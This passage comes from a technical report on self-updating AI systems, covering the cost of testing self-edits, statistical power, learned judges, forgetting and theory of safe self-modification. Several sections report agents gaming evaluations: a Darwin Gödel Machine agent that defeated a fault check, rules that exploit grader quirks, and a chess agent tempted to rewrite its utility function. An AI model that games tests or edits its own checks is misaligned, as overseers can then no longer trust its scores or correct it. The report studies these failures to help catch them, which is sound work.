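Changing the weights also affects data stored outside them. A language model processes text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. For each token, it computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses again when processing later tokens. The server caches these numbers so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, the keys and values take up about a third of a megabyte per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 33 GB.

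An update, even an adapter of half a gigabyte, can make the cached keys and values for every open conversation out of date, because the new weights would have produced different ones. The server can recompute the cache, which takes time, keep the old model in memory until its conversations end, or let the new model use the old cache and accept some errors.

Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, tested reuse on four model updates. Each new model had to find one item in a list about 32,000 tokens long, using either its own cache or its predecessor's:

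| Update | Own cache | Old cache |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 25.5% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 55.2% | 13.0% |

Many answers can change even when the total score stays similar. In the DeepSeek-V4-Flash update, reusing the old cache corrected 24 wrong answers but made 13 of the 49 right ones wrong. On three sets of questions about longer documents, reuse let that model start answering two to five times sooner, but its scores fell by 3 and 7 points on two of the sets.

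An old cache can also carry over the old model's behaviour. Tao and colleagues gave DeepSeek's cache to an earlier version of the model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. This version usually repeated the question and scored zero with its own cache, but it answered up to 91% of the questions correctly with DeepSeek's. Tests of a candidate should therefore start with an empty cache, or the score will reflect both versions.

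Reusing the old cache is less risky when the update is small. *PipelineRL* (2025) replaces a model's weights during training while the model is still writing an answer. Keeping the old cache rather than recomputing it made the output only slightly less faithful to the current weights. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a training run that also kept the old cache. *CacheReforge* (2026) explores having the server recompute only part of the cache when a model's adapters change.

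### The cost of reading its own code

A language model that edits its own scaffold has to read the code, which takes up room in the context, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. The 10,000-line scaffold is roughly 100,000 tokens. It takes up 0.4 MB on disk but adds 33 GB to the cache while the 70-billion-weight model reads it. The code also leaves less room for the task logs that show what needs fixing. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents used less context once they learned to view selected lines instead of whole files.

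No model can read its own weights into its context. Even at one token per weight, 70 billion weights would be far too long for any existing context, so a model has to examine them by writing a program that reads them and returns a short summary.

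## How much time and computing does a tested update take?

In published experiments, searching for a better coding agent by running test tasks has cost about $30 to $22,000 and taken 16 hours to two weeks. Much of the difference in cost comes from the price of the language models. Testing usually costs far more than writing the changes.

### The cost of one update

To update itself, a system has to propose a change, build the changed version, evaluate it and switch to it. Building means editing code or training weights. Most systems try several candidates before they find one worth keeping, so the cost of one accepted update is

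$$C=M\,(m+N\,t)+w$$

Here *M* is the number of candidates tried, and *N* is the number of test tasks each one attempts. Proposing and building a candidate takes *m*, each task takes *t*, and the switch takes *w*, all measured in either time or computing.

Suppose the coding assistant tries ten versions of its prompt. Each version costs 50 cents to write and is tested on 100 tasks at 20 cents per task. Switching to the new prompt costs $1. The update then costs $206, including $200 for testing. Making the writing free would save $5, while halving the number of test tasks would save $100.

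The same formula gives the total computing time. Running candidates side by side shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computing.

An update takes more computing to build when it changes the model's weights. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as reading it, because the computer also has to calculate gradients. Training an adapter on 10 million tokens therefore takes about as much arithmetic as reading 30 million. A single test task for a coding agent can involve several million tokens, so a small weight update may still take less computing to build than to test. Training a large model from scratch on trillions of tokens takes more computing than testing it.

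Switching to the new version is usually the step that takes the least time and computing. A scaffold only has to restart, while a model has to load its new weights and perhaps recompute the caches of open conversations.

### Where the money went

Zhang and colleagues estimate that one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took about two weeks. The run produced 80 new agents, so each cost about $275 on average, and a new one appeared roughly every four hours.

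The estimate prices testing at $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks, or $5.83 each, but doesn't separate the total cost of making agents from that of testing them. Giving all 80 agents 60 tasks would have cost $28,000, more than the whole run. The system spent less because each agent started with only ten tasks. If about half the agents went on to the next 50, roughly the share that could still edit code, the 80 agents attempted about 2,850 tasks in total, at a cost of $16,600. That is three quarters of the bill, and it excludes the further 140 tasks for the strongest agents, which cost about $820 per agent.

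Editing probably accounts for little of the remainder. An agent edits itself in much the same way as it solves a test task, so 80 edits at $5.83 each would cost less than $500, plus the cost of diagnosing what to change. This breakdown is rough, since the same method gives about $12,000 of testing for the versions without self-editing or without an archive, more than the roughly $10,000 those runs cost in total. The method may overestimate partly because weaker agents cost less to run. Zhang and colleagues found that better agents tended to cost more per task.

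On Polyglot, making an agent may have cost more than testing it on 60 tasks. The tests cost only $5 because a cheaper model solved the tasks, but the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet still wrote the edits, and each edit may have cost about $6.

Ren and colleagues later ran the Darwin Gödel Machine and two other systems with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much cheaper model. One was the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The other was their own method, ELITE, which runs no test tasks during its search. The number of edits in this table follows from the reported hours and edits per hour:

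| System | Edits tried | Test tasks run | Tokens | Hours | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | about 25 | 810 | 2,900 million | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | about 59 | 800 | 2,100 million | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | about 80 | 0 | 80 million | 4.9 | $8 |

Each edit in ELITE took about a million tokens and 10 cents. If the Darwin Gödel Machine's 25 edits each took the same amounts, together they accounted for less than 1% of its tokens and about 6% of its cost, and testing accounted for nearly all the rest.

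The run cost $45 instead of $22,000 because it was smaller and used a cheaper model. It had 810 test tasks, perhaps a quarter to a third as many as the original. The larger saving came from the cost per task, which fell from $5.83 to about 5 cents.

### Why small gains are expensive to confirm

An agent that solves half of all tasks will sometimes solve 35 out of 60 and sometimes 25, so a small difference between two versions' scores may be due to chance.

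The number of tasks needed to confirm a gain depends on how certain the tester wants to be. Testers commonly accept a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good versions (the error rate) and require an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of the expected size (the power).

Suppose both versions succeed on about half of their tasks, and each attempts *n* tasks chosen independently. The difference between their success rates then has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of √(1/2*n*). To meet the standard, the real gain *d* has to be 2.8 times as large. Of this, 1.96 puts the threshold beyond most chance results, and another 0.84 ensures that a real gain passes it 80% of the time. Setting *d* equal to 2.8√(1/2*n*) and solving for *n* gives

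$$n\approx\frac{3.92}{d^2}$$

Detecting a gain of ten percentage points (*d* = 0.10) takes 392 tasks per version, and detecting a gain of two points takes 9,800. Halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks because that number is proportional to 1/*d*².

By this standard, a test with 60 tasks per version can reliably detect only gains of about 26 points or more. Using all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified lowers that to about nine points. Confirming a gain of two points would take more tasks than the benchmark has, and at the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of $5.83 per task, it would cost about $114,000 to test both versions.

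Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce this number considerably. Some tasks are easy enough for both versions and others are too hard for either, and only the tasks where the results differ help to show which version is better. If the results differ on a fraction *q* of the tasks, the required number is about

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,(q-d^2)}{d^2}$$

Suppose that on 15% of all tasks the new version succeeds and the old one fails, and that on 5% the reverse happens. The results then differ on 20% of tasks and the gain is ten percentage points, so 149 tasks are enough.

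| Gain | Different tasks, per version | Same tasks, if results differ on 20% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 points | 392 | 149 |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 619 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 3,912 |

The tester can also store the old version's results and run only the new version. Confirming a two-point gain would then cost about $23,000, still more than the entire Darwin Gödel Machine run.

Pairing helps less when an agent's results on the same task vary from run to run, because two versions will then often differ by chance. Running each task several times averages out this noise, but it doesn't show how the agent would do on other tasks.

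Testing many candidates also makes false positives more likely. If none of 80 candidates were better than the old version, about two would still appear significantly better by chance, so the winner needs a second test on new tasks.

A search doesn't have to meet this standard for every candidate, because a poor choice of parent wastes only a few edits. Testing each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 agents on even 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000. Later systems were designed to get more information from each test or to replace some tests with cheaper substitutes.

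### Judging an agent by its descendants

A high score doesn't guarantee that an agent is a good starting point for further changes. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, estimate an agent's promise from its own results and those of all its descendants:

$$\text{promise}(a)=\frac{\text{tasks that } a \text{ and its descendants solved}}{\text{tasks that } a \text{ and its descendants attempted}}$$

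Suppose agent A solved 6 of its 10 tasks, but its descendants solved only 8 of 30. Agent B solved 4 of 10, and its descendants solved 18 of 30. A has the better score, but its promise is 35% (14 of 40), compared with 55% (22 of 40) for B, so the system will usually edit B next. It randomly draws a plausible success rate for each agent and edits the one with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so it still has a chance of being chosen.

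The system uses tests more efficiently because each result also counts towards every ancestor of the agent that produced it. After each test, it also decides whether to run another or make a new agent, so it can abandon an agent that fails its first few tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests each new agent in fixed batches. Under the paper's settings, 800 tests are enough for about 55 agents, an average of roughly 15 each.

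Wang and colleagues tested whether promise predicts later success by comparing it with the best score among each agent's descendants, leaving out the results most directly tied to that score. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for promise and 0.29 for the measure the Darwin Gödel Machine uses. These figures give more weight to estimates based on more tests. When every estimate counted equally, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.41, so promise had a much smaller advantage on these tasks.

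With 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine took 517 CPU-hours (one CPU-hour is one processor reserved for an hour) on SWE-bench, while the Darwin Gödel Machine took 1,231. On Polyglot, they took 347 and 2,385. Much of the saving probably comes from starting a new job as soon as a processor becomes free, instead of leaving it idle until a batch finishes. The cost of model calls may not fall as much. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, the Huxley-Gödel Machine took about a third as long but cost two thirds as much, and it was allowed more parallel workers.

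The final SWE-bench scores were 56.7% and 53.3%, a difference of two tasks out of 60. In a larger run, Wang and colleagues used 8,000 tests to raise the score on all 500 tasks from 53.2% to 61.4%. On SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, the score on tasks not used in the search rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. That is about 11 more tasks out of 207, too few to rule out chance without comparing the results task by task.

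When each agent is tested so little, its prospects depend largely on its relatives' results. An unusually good agent may get few chances because its relatives score poorly, and a harmful change may go unnoticed when an agent's relatives score well. Reusing the same small set of tasks also favours changes that suit those tasks. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its score from 60.0% to 88.3% on the 60 tasks it searched with, but gained only 1.3 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks.

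Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine also makes its tests more informative by giving extra weight to tasks that some earlier agent has failed, since a task that every agent solves provides little information. More agents then attempt the same tasks, so their logs can be compared without extra tests. But an agent's raw score may be lower simply because it received harder tasks, so the final comparison needs to use the same tasks for every agent.

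### Replacing some tests with a learned judge

A test task takes a lot of computing because the agent may call a model dozens of times to solve it. Having another model judge the finished work takes less, but a fixed judge may miss certain flaws, and the agents may learn to exploit this. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judges improve along with the agents they evaluate.

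The system divides its search into periods. During each period, the same judge grades all the agents. Meanwhile, the search develops rival judges and scores them on examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded. At the end of the period, the best rival replaces the current judge only if it scores higher on these examples. The system then deletes the old judge's grades, because two judges may grade the same work differently.

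Replacing a judge takes additional computing because earlier work needs new grades. The system keeps the agents' old outputs so they don't have to repeat their tasks, and it regrades an output only when the search returns to the agent that produced it. It also waits longer before each successive replacement. If each replacement comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, total regrading stays below twice the number of evaluations in the whole run.

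For programming, the judge is a code reviewer that supplements the ordinary tests. On held-out Polyglot tasks, the system scored 71.7%, compared with 69.9% for a similar system with a fixed evaluator. It used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer search tokens to reach its best agents. This may be partly because one edit can improve both the programmer and the reviewer, since 90% of the accepted edits changed code that they shared.

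The largest saving was in grading mathematical proofs, where the system found a better grader using a third of the resources that the fixed-evaluator system used for search. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, the two systems performed similarly when they used the same number of tokens. The fixed-evaluator system then stopped improving and scored 75.0% on held-out tasks, while the other kept improving and reached 82.1%.

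A learned judge can be consistently biased. The fixed-evaluator system's best paper reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer treated both kinds of paper similarly but was less accurate overall than the lenient one. On DeepSWE, only the best reviewer rejected most of the patches that failed the tests.

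This matters most where no test can catch the judge's mistakes. The system's paper-writing agent raised its acceptance rate from 21.8% to 38.8% at about the same search cost, but all the reviewers were AI systems, so it may have learned either to write better papers or to please AI reviewers. The known answers also cost money, because people had to grade the proofs and decide which papers to accept.

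### Updating without running test tasks

Ren and colleagues' method, ELITE, sets *N* to zero during the search. In each of ten rounds, it proposes seven improvements to the current agent and builds each one separately. Simple scripts check whether each candidate loads, has the required parts and changes only permitted files. A language model then reads the code of the candidates that pass, chooses changes that work well together and writes them into one new version. If this version passes a slightly stricter check, it replaces the current agent.

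For example, one candidate let the agent's command tool return very long outputs, and another made the tool report whether a command had failed. The next version did both. A system that keeps only the best candidate would have lost one of these improvements or had to discover it again later.

After three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE's agents averaged 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, up from 60.0%. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines reached 86.7% and 88.3%. On two benchmarks that none of the systems had used in its search, ELITE did better:

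| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Initial agent | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 73.3% | 69.3% |

A likely reason is that ELITE never received its scores on the 60 tasks, so it couldn't adapt to those tasks. Another experiment supports this. When the researchers tested all seven candidates in every round and kept the highest scorer, the SWE-bench Pro score rose to 91.7%, but the scores on the other two benchmarks fell to 70.0% and 62.0%. This version needed 210 tests per round, and they ran it only once.

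ELITE can replace a good agent with a worse one without detecting the drop. In one run that the researchers examined afterwards, two of the five accepted updates lowered the score, although the final agent reached 86.7%. One of the seven candidates in the first successful round scored only 3.3%. Without the automatic checks, the final agents averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly below the initial agent, and did much worse on the other benchmarks.

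Those checks show only that the program runs, not whether it solves problems better. They also reject good candidates. In the run above, six of the seven rejections at the first check were mistakes. ELITE has worked so far because its model judged code well enough, and there is little evidence on whether it would keep doing so over many more rounds. The researchers also gave the three systems different budgets, so the comparison doesn't show which would do best for the same money.

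Someone still has to test the final version to find out whether the search worked. But this takes 160 runs, one for each task in these three sets, compared with about 800 for the other systems' searches.

### When an update pays for itself

An update that costs *C* and saves *s* on each later task pays for itself after

$$\frac{C}{s}\ \text{tasks}$$

At a saving of 10 cents per task, a $22,000 search breaks even after 220,000 tasks and an $8 search after 80. The 10 cents is an assumption, and the real saving could be much larger or negative.

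A better agent may cost more to run, for example because it makes several attempts at each task. The saving therefore has to include the value of the additional successes:

$$s=(\text{increase in success rate}\times\text{value of a solved task})-\text{increase in running cost}$$

Suppose a solved task is worth $20 and the success rate rises by 30 percentage points, as it did for the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench. The additional successes are worth an average of $6 per task. If the new agent costs $1 more per task to run, the net gain is $5, and the $22,000 search breaks even after 4,400 tasks. If the success rate rose by only two points, the additional successes would be worth 40 cents per task, and the new agent would lose an average of 60 cents per task compared with the old one.

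In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) choose which agent to build on by giving half the weight to its benchmark score, a quarter to its cost in dollars and a quarter to the time it takes. The right weights depend on how the agent will be used. A company whose customers are waiting may care more about time, while one that runs its agents overnight may care mainly about cost.

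*C* should include the time and computing used by failed searches. If only one search in four produces an update worth keeping, that update has to save at least as much as all four searches used. *C* should also include the test that confirms the gain. For a small improvement, this test can take more time and computing than the improvement will ever save. In that case, it may be better to accept some uncertainty or to test several small changes together.

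Whether an update breaks even also depends on how long the gain lasts. At 1,000 tasks a day, a $22,000 search that saves 10 cents per task takes 220 days to repay its cost. If a new model makes the improvement useless after 30 days, the update will recover only $3,000.

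## How do repeated self-updates go wrong, and how are bad ones caught?

Repeated self-updates go wrong mainly because unnoticed errors accumulate and because changes that don't help can still pass noisy tests. Training can also erase old skills, and a system can learn to score well on a test without getting better at the task. Comparing each candidate with the old version on new tasks catches many bad updates, but only if those tasks test whatever the update broke.

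### Small errors add up

Suppose each update has a 1% chance of doing harm that nobody notices. If the updates are independent, the chance that none of the first 100 does such harm is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

The chance of at least one hidden fault after 100 updates is therefore 63%. Lowering it to 5% would require a risk of about one in 2,000 per update.

Assuming that faults are independent may be too optimistic for a system that makes its own updates. If one update breaks the code that reads test results, later faulty edits are more likely to get through. A later update might repair an earlier fault by luck, but nobody can count on that.

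### Chance passes for progress

Testing reduces the risk of unnoticed harm, but the tests also make mistakes. Suppose a test accepts 5% of useless changes by chance. If the system tries 20 useless changes, the chance that it accepts at least one is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

A system can accept more useless changes than useful ones. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 proposed changes are real improvements, and the test detects 80% of them but also passes 5% of the 950 useless ones. The system then accepts 40 good changes and about 48 useless ones.

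Many systems use a weaker rule and keep any change that raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models, with another model proposing changes to their prompts. It scored the changes on the same 40 maths problems in every round and used 120 other problems to check whether each accepted change had helped. In one experiment, the original prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so the system had one large improvement to find. Even so, 30% to 42% of the changes it accepted brought no benefit. When no real improvement was available, the system accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were useless or harmful. The most fragile model lost 4.9 points.

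ZayxShawn's alternative treats each test as a series of bets on the new version. The old and new versions attempt the same problems, and the system ignores problems where both succeed or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds, and halves it whenever only the old one does. It accepts the change if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, while one early loss raises the number of wins needed to ten. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the system checks it.

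This method found the planted improvement in every run and accepted nothing else. When the available improvement was smaller, about 18 points, it gained 14 of them. But the 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so testing 20 useless candidates could raise the chance of at least one false acceptance to about 64%.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) instead spreads a fixed error allowance over all the tests. A simple version would allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and so on, keeping the total within 5%. The paper's allowance shrinks more slowly, but later changes still need stronger evidence than earlier ones. The paper includes a caveat that its results don't prove the complete system safe.

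If the real gains are small, choosing between candidates can be no better than chance. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied this on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. When they tested each candidate once, the higher score identified the better of two candidates 49.7% of the time. AI judges did no better. The best of 100 candidates for each task did raise the success rate by about three points more than luck could explain. But the searches couldn't reliably find such improvements, so the recorded scores rose from round to round while the agents didn't improve.

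### Fitting the test tasks

A system that uses the same tasks in every round may also learn their peculiarities. In *DarwinX* (2026), the score on the tasks that guided the search rose from 50.5% to 100%, but the agent solved only 68.3% of the held-out tasks.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) contains a more extreme case. A coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. It could check its predictions against six models, and over 34 attempts the error for those models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. For a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

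Such overfitting makes the score misleading, but it doesn't always make the system worse. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) describes a search that chose versions by their scores on the same tasks it learned from. The result scored 100% on those tasks and 66.7% on the final test. That was still higher than the 63.6% the agent scored without evolved instructions, and close to the 67.3% the same search reached with held-out selection. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) also reports runs in which held-out scores did not show the peak and decline that harmful overfitting would produce.

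### Beating the test instead of doing the task

A change can also raise the score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Sakana AI reported that one Darwin Gödel Machine agent raised its score by defeating the check for a fault instead of fixing the fault.

Less deliberate versions of this may be common. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains reported for several self-improvement methods. From each improved agent's instructions, they took the one-sentence rule that seemed most responsible and gave it to the original agent. That rule alone reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. It typically suited a quirk of the evaluation, such as a grader that gave credit for only one answer format. After they repaired the evaluations with such flaws, the same agents' median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

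More test tasks wouldn't have exposed these shortcuts, because the scores did rise. A person had to read the changes or repair the grader.

### New training erases old skills

Changing a model's weights brings another risk, called catastrophic forgetting. Training on a new task can overwrite weights that an old skill depends on.

In a toy model with a single weight, *w*, the error on the old task is (*w* − 1)² and the error on the new one is (*w* − 3)². The old training left *w* at 1. Training only on the new task moves it to 3, which removes the new error but raises the old one from 0 to 4. Training equally on both tasks moves it to 2, where each error is 1. A real model has billions of weights, so training on both tasks can often find settings that suit both, but training on the new task alone does not favor those settings.

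One remedy is replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones. The old examples may no longer be available, so *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) has the model generate substitutes before the new training begins.

How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning on given examples with reinforcement learning in *Retaining by Doing*. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and did at least as well on the new tasks. They attribute the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own current outputs. If the model already gives a good answer occasionally, making that answer more common may require only a small change.

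*RL's Razor* (2025) supports this explanation. It measured how much training changed the probabilities a model assigned to possible answers. Models forgot more when these probabilities changed more, and reinforcement learning changed them less.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting, though. In experiments with robot models, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) prevented it by combining reinforcement learning with a large pretrained model and a small adapter, and removing any one of the three brought the forgetting back. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), every training run eventually made the model so bad at following instructions that its score fell to zero. The method prompted the same model to carry out parts of its own training, so the training destroyed a skill that the method needed. To avoid this, the researchers stopped training before the score collapsed, and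 they also considered a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

### Training on its own output

A model that learns from text it wrote itself can gradually lose the outputs it rarely produces. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times and then make a new die whose probabilities match the results, the new die will never roll a face that didn't come up, and neither will any die made from it. Ten rolls miss at least one face about 73% of the time. If the process continues long enough, only one face remains.

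In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated a similar effect, now known as model collapse, in generative models. Rare kinds of output disappear first, and the text may eventually stop resembling the original data. But *Technohybridism* (2026) cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who avoided collapse by adding generated data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. In the die example, this means keeping the original rolls in every later calculation, so no face that appears in them can disappear.

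A system can also filter its output before training on it, but the filter has to bring in information from outside the model. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) studied models that train repeatedly on programs they wrote. Whether a program compiled or ran properly was a useful guide to its correctness, but the model's own review was not. AlphaZero had an outside check because the rules of the game determined who had won. Even with such a filter, a model's output may become less varied, because a model that writes only short, easy programs can pass every time.

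### When a perfect reasoner can safely change itself

Better data and more careful tests would reduce these failures, but even an agent with perfect reasoning can ruin itself if it judges changes in the wrong way. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that chooses its next version along with each action, as in Hibbard's model. The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates how a modification will change its later behaviour and evaluates the resulting future with its current utility function.

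In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. A bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the highest value. If the agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, the replacement looks perfect. If it judges the future by its current function, the replacement looks bad, because the new version would have no reason to win at chess. An agent that doesn't anticipate the effects of the replacement has no reason to avoid it.

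Everitt and colleagues strengthen Hibbard's result by defining agents for which every optimal policy, not just one, essentially leaves itself unchanged. These agents can still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code that behaves the same way.

### How small mistakes can grow

Their proof requires an agent that always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that the guarantee fails if the agent's choices can be worse than the best by up to a small amount ε (epsilon).

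The problem comes from discounting. With a discount of γ per step, a loss of size *L* that begins *t* − 1 steps from now counts today as only γ^(*t*−1)*L*. The agent may therefore accept a modification that causes this loss whenever the discounted amount is no more than ε. Since the total value still available from any point is at most 1/(1 − γ), the worst possible loss by step *t* is

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

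With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent can have at most 10 units of future value, and the possible loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps:

| Step | Worst possible loss |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount. These agents lose some value, but they never choose a modification that looks worse to them. For example, if the utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, they lose at most about 0.2 units out of 10, however long they run.

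These are worst cases. The model lets the agent change itself in any way at any time, and includes no people who could correct it or restore an earlier version. Real systems may deteriorate much more slowly or not at all. But an update test that covers only the next few tasks has a similar weakness, because it gives little or no weight to harm that appears later.

### When a self-changing system can still learn

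*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, from 2025, shows that a system can also change itself until it can no longer learn much from its data. The paper considers all the prediction rules a system could reach by modifying itself. The capacity of this family of rules (its VC dimension) is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible combination of yes and no.

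Suppose the system labels points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 99 can match any labels on 100 points, even random ones, so a perfect fit to those points is no evidence that it will label the next one correctly. If the system raises the degree whenever that improves the fit, it can keep choosing polynomials flexible enough to match any labels, even as it collects more data.

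The paper proves that a system keeps a general guarantee of learning from enough data if and only if the capacity of the whole set of versions it can reach stays below a fixed limit. Under the paper's update rule, the system accepts a change only if the error on validation data falls by more than the possible measurement error plus a margin τ (tau), and the new version belongs to a limited family that the designers chose beforehand. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30%, the lowest possible error is 10% and τ is two points, the system can accept at most ten changes. It can reuse the validation data, provided the designers fixed the family and thresholds before looking at that data.

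This rule is hard to apply to a coding agent because nobody has a practical way to calculate the capacity of an agent that can write its own tools. Large neural networks also often work well without meeting such strict conditions. The guarantee fails if the agent can loosen the acceptance rule, so something must protect the rule from the agent.

### A good first update guarantees nothing about the next

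Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, published in September, deal more directly with agents that edit their scaffolds. These agents usually learn from failed tasks, so an edit may fix those and break others. The overall gain is at least

$$L-(1-Z)\,\delta$$

where *L* is the gain that comes from failed tasks, *Z* is the share of tasks the agent currently fails, and δ (delta) is the largest average change allowed on the rest. Suppose the agent fails 40% of its tasks, and an edit to fix them adds six points to the overall score. If performance on the other 60% changes by at most five points on average, the edit loses at most three points there. The overall gain is then at least three points.

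Cai and colleagues add allowances for measurement error and prove that, with high probability, the guaranteed gains from accepted updates add up. They also prove that a successful first update doesn't guarantee another. In their example, an agent faces four equally common tasks and can solve one. The first update lets it solve a second, raising its score from 25% to 50%. Two such systems can have the same candidates, test results and updated agents up to this point, and propose the same next edit. In one system, the edit lets the agent solve a third task, while in the other, neither that edit nor any later one has any effect.

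No test of the first update can tell these systems apart. A test of how well an agent performs its tasks therefore can't show whether it will keep improving. That requires testing the agent's later edits, as in the hyperagent experiments.

### A procedure for catching bad updates

A system can combine the main remedies in five steps:

1. Freeze the candidate, including its code, weights, prompt and settings.
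2. Test it on fresh held-out tasks that played no part in producing or selecting it.
3. Run the old version on the same tasks and compare the results.
4. Give the new version a small share of the real work, and increase the share if nothing goes wrong.
5. Keep a rollback copy of the old version, and return to it if performance falls.

The candidate must not be able to edit the tests, the acceptance rule or the rollback copy.

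Freezing a candidate ensures that the version people release is the one they tested. It catches last-minute changes but doesn't show whether the candidate is any good. If the agent keeps notes, it will start changing again as soon as it returns to work.

Testing on fresh tasks catches edits that scored well through luck or overfitting. One night, the household agent that Fan and colleagues studied made an edit that seemed to help in its own tests, though the gain was always small enough that it could plausibly be chance. Tests on reserved tasks didn't confirm the gain, and the agent withdrew the edit. *VERSE* (2026) tested a system that also revises its own method of making improvements. On tasks newer than those used for selection, the system's agents scored 41.1% when it verified its revisions and 31.8% when it didn't. Fresh tasks don't expose a faulty grader, because an edit that exploits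 the grader will work on them too. They also stop being fresh once their results influence the next edit.

Comparing a candidate with the previous version task by task catches forgetting, which an average can hide. If the candidate fixes ten tasks and breaks eight, its average still rises. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) makes this comparison on one set of held-out tasks and keeps a separate set for the final evaluation. But comparing only with the previous version can miss a slow decline. If ten updates each lower performance by one point, too little to notice, they lower it by ten points in total. An occasional comparison with a much older version would catch this.

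The comparison can also be too strict. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) points out that a ban on getting worse at old tasks may block an update that is necessary because the environment has changed. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, about a third of 288 proposed edits seemed to meet the target in a separate evaluation, but only two had passed the original test. The separate evaluation was also noisy, so some of the rejected edits may not have been real improvements.

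Gradual release catches rare failures and reveals differences between the tests and real work. If a fault affects one task in 1,000, a test with 100 tasks has about a 10% chance of triggering it, while the first 1,000 real tasks have a 63% chance. Someone still has to recognize the failure, and it harms the users who encounter it. A gradual release can also end before slow-building harm appears.

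Keeping a rollback copy limits how long a known fault can do damage, but restoring it can't recover files the bad version deleted or recall messages it sent. The bad version may also have written misleading notes or training data, which the restored version will use unless someone removes them. If the fault came in 30 updates ago, a full rollback also discards every good update since then. Rollback copies may also take up a lot of storage.

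## When is it better to wait than to update at once?

It is better to wait when the performance lost by keeping the old version for now is too small to justify the work of an update. Much of that work, such as testing and switching versions, stays about the same however many improvements the update contains. A system that collects improvements and installs them together does this work only once, but until then it runs a version that is worse than it could be. The performance it loses this way is its staleness.

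### The best interval between updates

Let *K* be the cost of an update and *T* the number of hours between updates. Suppose staleness grows steadily, so that *t* hours after an update the system loses *gt* per hour compared with the best version it could be running. Over the whole interval, the loss adds up to *gT*²/2 (the area of a triangle with base *T* and height *gT*). Adding *K* and dividing by *T* gives the average cost per hour:

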